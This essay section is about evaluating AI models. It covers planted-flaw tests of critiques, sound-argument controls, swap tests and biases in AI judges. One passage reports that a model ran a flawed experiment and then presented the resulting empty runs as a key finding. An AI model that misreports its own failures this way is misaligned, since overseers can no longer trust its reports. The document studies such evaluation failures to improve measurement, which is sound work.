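The research group Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work shows the limits of averages. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Hong and colleagues also warn that the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones.

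If a scoring scheme for critiques gives equal credit for clarity, politeness, organisation, restating the argument and finding the flaw, a reply that misses the flaw can still score 80%. The evaluator should report separately whether the model found the flaw.

Technical failures can also look like weakness on one type of question. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human evaluators can make the same mistake, especially with questions that need long answers, so they should count empty and cut-off replies separately.

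A model may score low on critiques because they are harder, not because of a coverage gap. To investigate, a developer can count the critique requests in the training data and check the reward model's accuracy on each type of question. For example, experts could pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs of explanations and 400 pairs of critiques. If the reward model matched their choices on 75% of the explanation pairs and 52% of the critique pairs, its scores for critiques would be barely better than chance. The margins of error would be 4 to 5 percentage points, so the difference would be clear. The developer would still need the retraining experiment from the previous section to confirm the cause.

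### Testing critiques of arguments

To plant a flaw, an evaluator takes an argument that experts accept as sound and makes a copy with one faulty step. The two versions share a topic and style and are nearly the same length, so none of these can reveal which one is flawed. The evaluator then asks for comments on each version in separate conversations, wording the request as a user would. The request doesn't mention a mistake, because that would make the task much easier.

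The sound versions are essential as controls. Suppose a model claims to find a flaw in 70% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones:

| Arguments | Model claims a flaw | Model claims no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed | 70 | 30 |
| 100 sound | 50 | 50 |

The model sorts only 60% of the arguments correctly, even though it objects to 70% of the flawed ones. Random guessing would sort 50% correctly. Of the 120 arguments the model objects to, 70 (58%) are flawed, so someone who already knew that half of the arguments were flawed would learn very little from an objection. If only one argument in five were flawed, 26% of the model's objections would be to flawed arguments.

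Many of the 70 apparent successes may also be luck. Suppose the model really detects some share *d* of the flaws, and objects to half of all other arguments whether or not they are sound. Then

0.70 = d + 0.50 × (1 − d)

which gives d = 0.40. So the model may be detecting only 40% of the flaws. This is why a reply should count as a success only if it identifies the planted flaw, and not merely because it says that something is wrong.

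The evaluator needs enough sound arguments as well as flawed ones. Liang and colleagues had only 40 sound arguments. If a model wrongly objects to about half of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the large increases they found but too large to distinguish two models with similar rates.

Two other features of their experiments are worth copying. They measured how each model's replies changed from its own baseline on the same arguments, so a few mislabelled arguments would matter less. When they tested olympiad proofs, they had the model choose one of four verdicts, from "Incorrect" to "Correct", and compared its choice with the grade in the dataset. This requires no judge, although the right verdict doesn't show that the model had the right reason.

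A *swap test* checks whether a critique is generic. The evaluator shows raters a critique and two arguments, one of which prompted it, and asks which argument the critique fits better. The arguments should be about the same subject but have different flaws, because if the subjects differ, any mention of the subject will give away the answer.

The speed-camera argument from the previous section could be one of the pair. In the other version, the town chooses which junctions get cameras by lottery and compares them with the rest, but it changes how it records accidents at the junctions that get them. The objection about the unlucky year fits only the original, while the generic reply fits both.

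Raters who can't tell which argument a critique fits will be right half the time. If a share *s* of the critiques are specific enough to match correctly and raters guess on the rest, their accuracy will be

s + (1 − s)/2

An accuracy of 75% would therefore mean that about half of the critiques were specific. No published study of chatbots' critiques seems to have used this test, so how current models would score is unknown.

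A critique can pass the swap test and still be false, like Sonnet 4.6's confident objection to a correct olympiad proof. It can also mention a planted flaw in passing among a dozen weak complaints. Evaluators therefore need the swap test, planted flaws and sound arguments as controls, and should count the false objections in each reply. Planted flaws also tend to be cleaner than mistakes in real arguments, so the test should include some real arguments that experts have assessed.

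### Using AI models as judges

Reading thousands of critiques is expensive, so evaluators often use AI models as judges. These judges may rank models correctly but still give badly inflated scores. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a Center for AI Safety test in which an AI judge ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. Judging that work required opening design files in professional software, which AI models do poorly, so the errors may be smaller for plain text. Even so, a judge that can compare two models may be unable to determine whether 10% or 30% of a model's critiques are generic.

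According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early research found that AI judges agreed closely with people but tended to favour longer answers and their own. Favouring their own answers is a particular problem when evaluators are testing for a stylistic fault, because a model that overuses a phrase may also rate it highly.

To measure this bias, an evaluator has to separate it from quality, since a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, keeps the answer fixed and calculates

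answer rank bias = average rank from other models − rank from its own model

If other models rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 2. The answer's quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same text.

Raw comparisons between a judge's scores for its own work and for other models' work can mislead in either direction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounding factors. Two of the ten judges used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings, so their scores barely separated good work from bad. As the title indicates, labels naming a text's author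 can bias a judge, so evaluators should remove them.

Using a different model as the judge may not prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* also cites research showing that judges can favour models from their own family and even unrelated models that behave similarly. Liang and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 to score replies from five Claude models, including its own. Any such bias matters less for their main results, which compare each model with itself, than it would for a ranking of Claude against GPT-5.6.

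Answer rank bias can't detect a preference that all the judges share. If every model favors the phrase "voice barely above a whisper", the other judges will rank a story containing it as highly as the model that wrote it does, and the bias will be zero. Revel and colleagues found a possible case of shared preference in pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human raters both before and after training on the raters' choices. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference in those pairs, it agreed with the humans only 34% of the time. The raters may have chosen carelessly, but the two AI models may also have shared a preference that the raters didn't have.

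Evaluators therefore need people to check a random sample of the judge's decisions. They can use the results to correct the judge's totals:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 15% of critiques as generic. In a human-checked sample, it detects half of the generic critiques and wrongly flags 5% of the specific ones. The corrected share of generic critiques is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 22%. The error rates may differ between human and model text, as they did for Boggia's Italian detector, so each source needs its own sample. Human checkers looking for stock phrasing should read answers in batches instead of one at a time.
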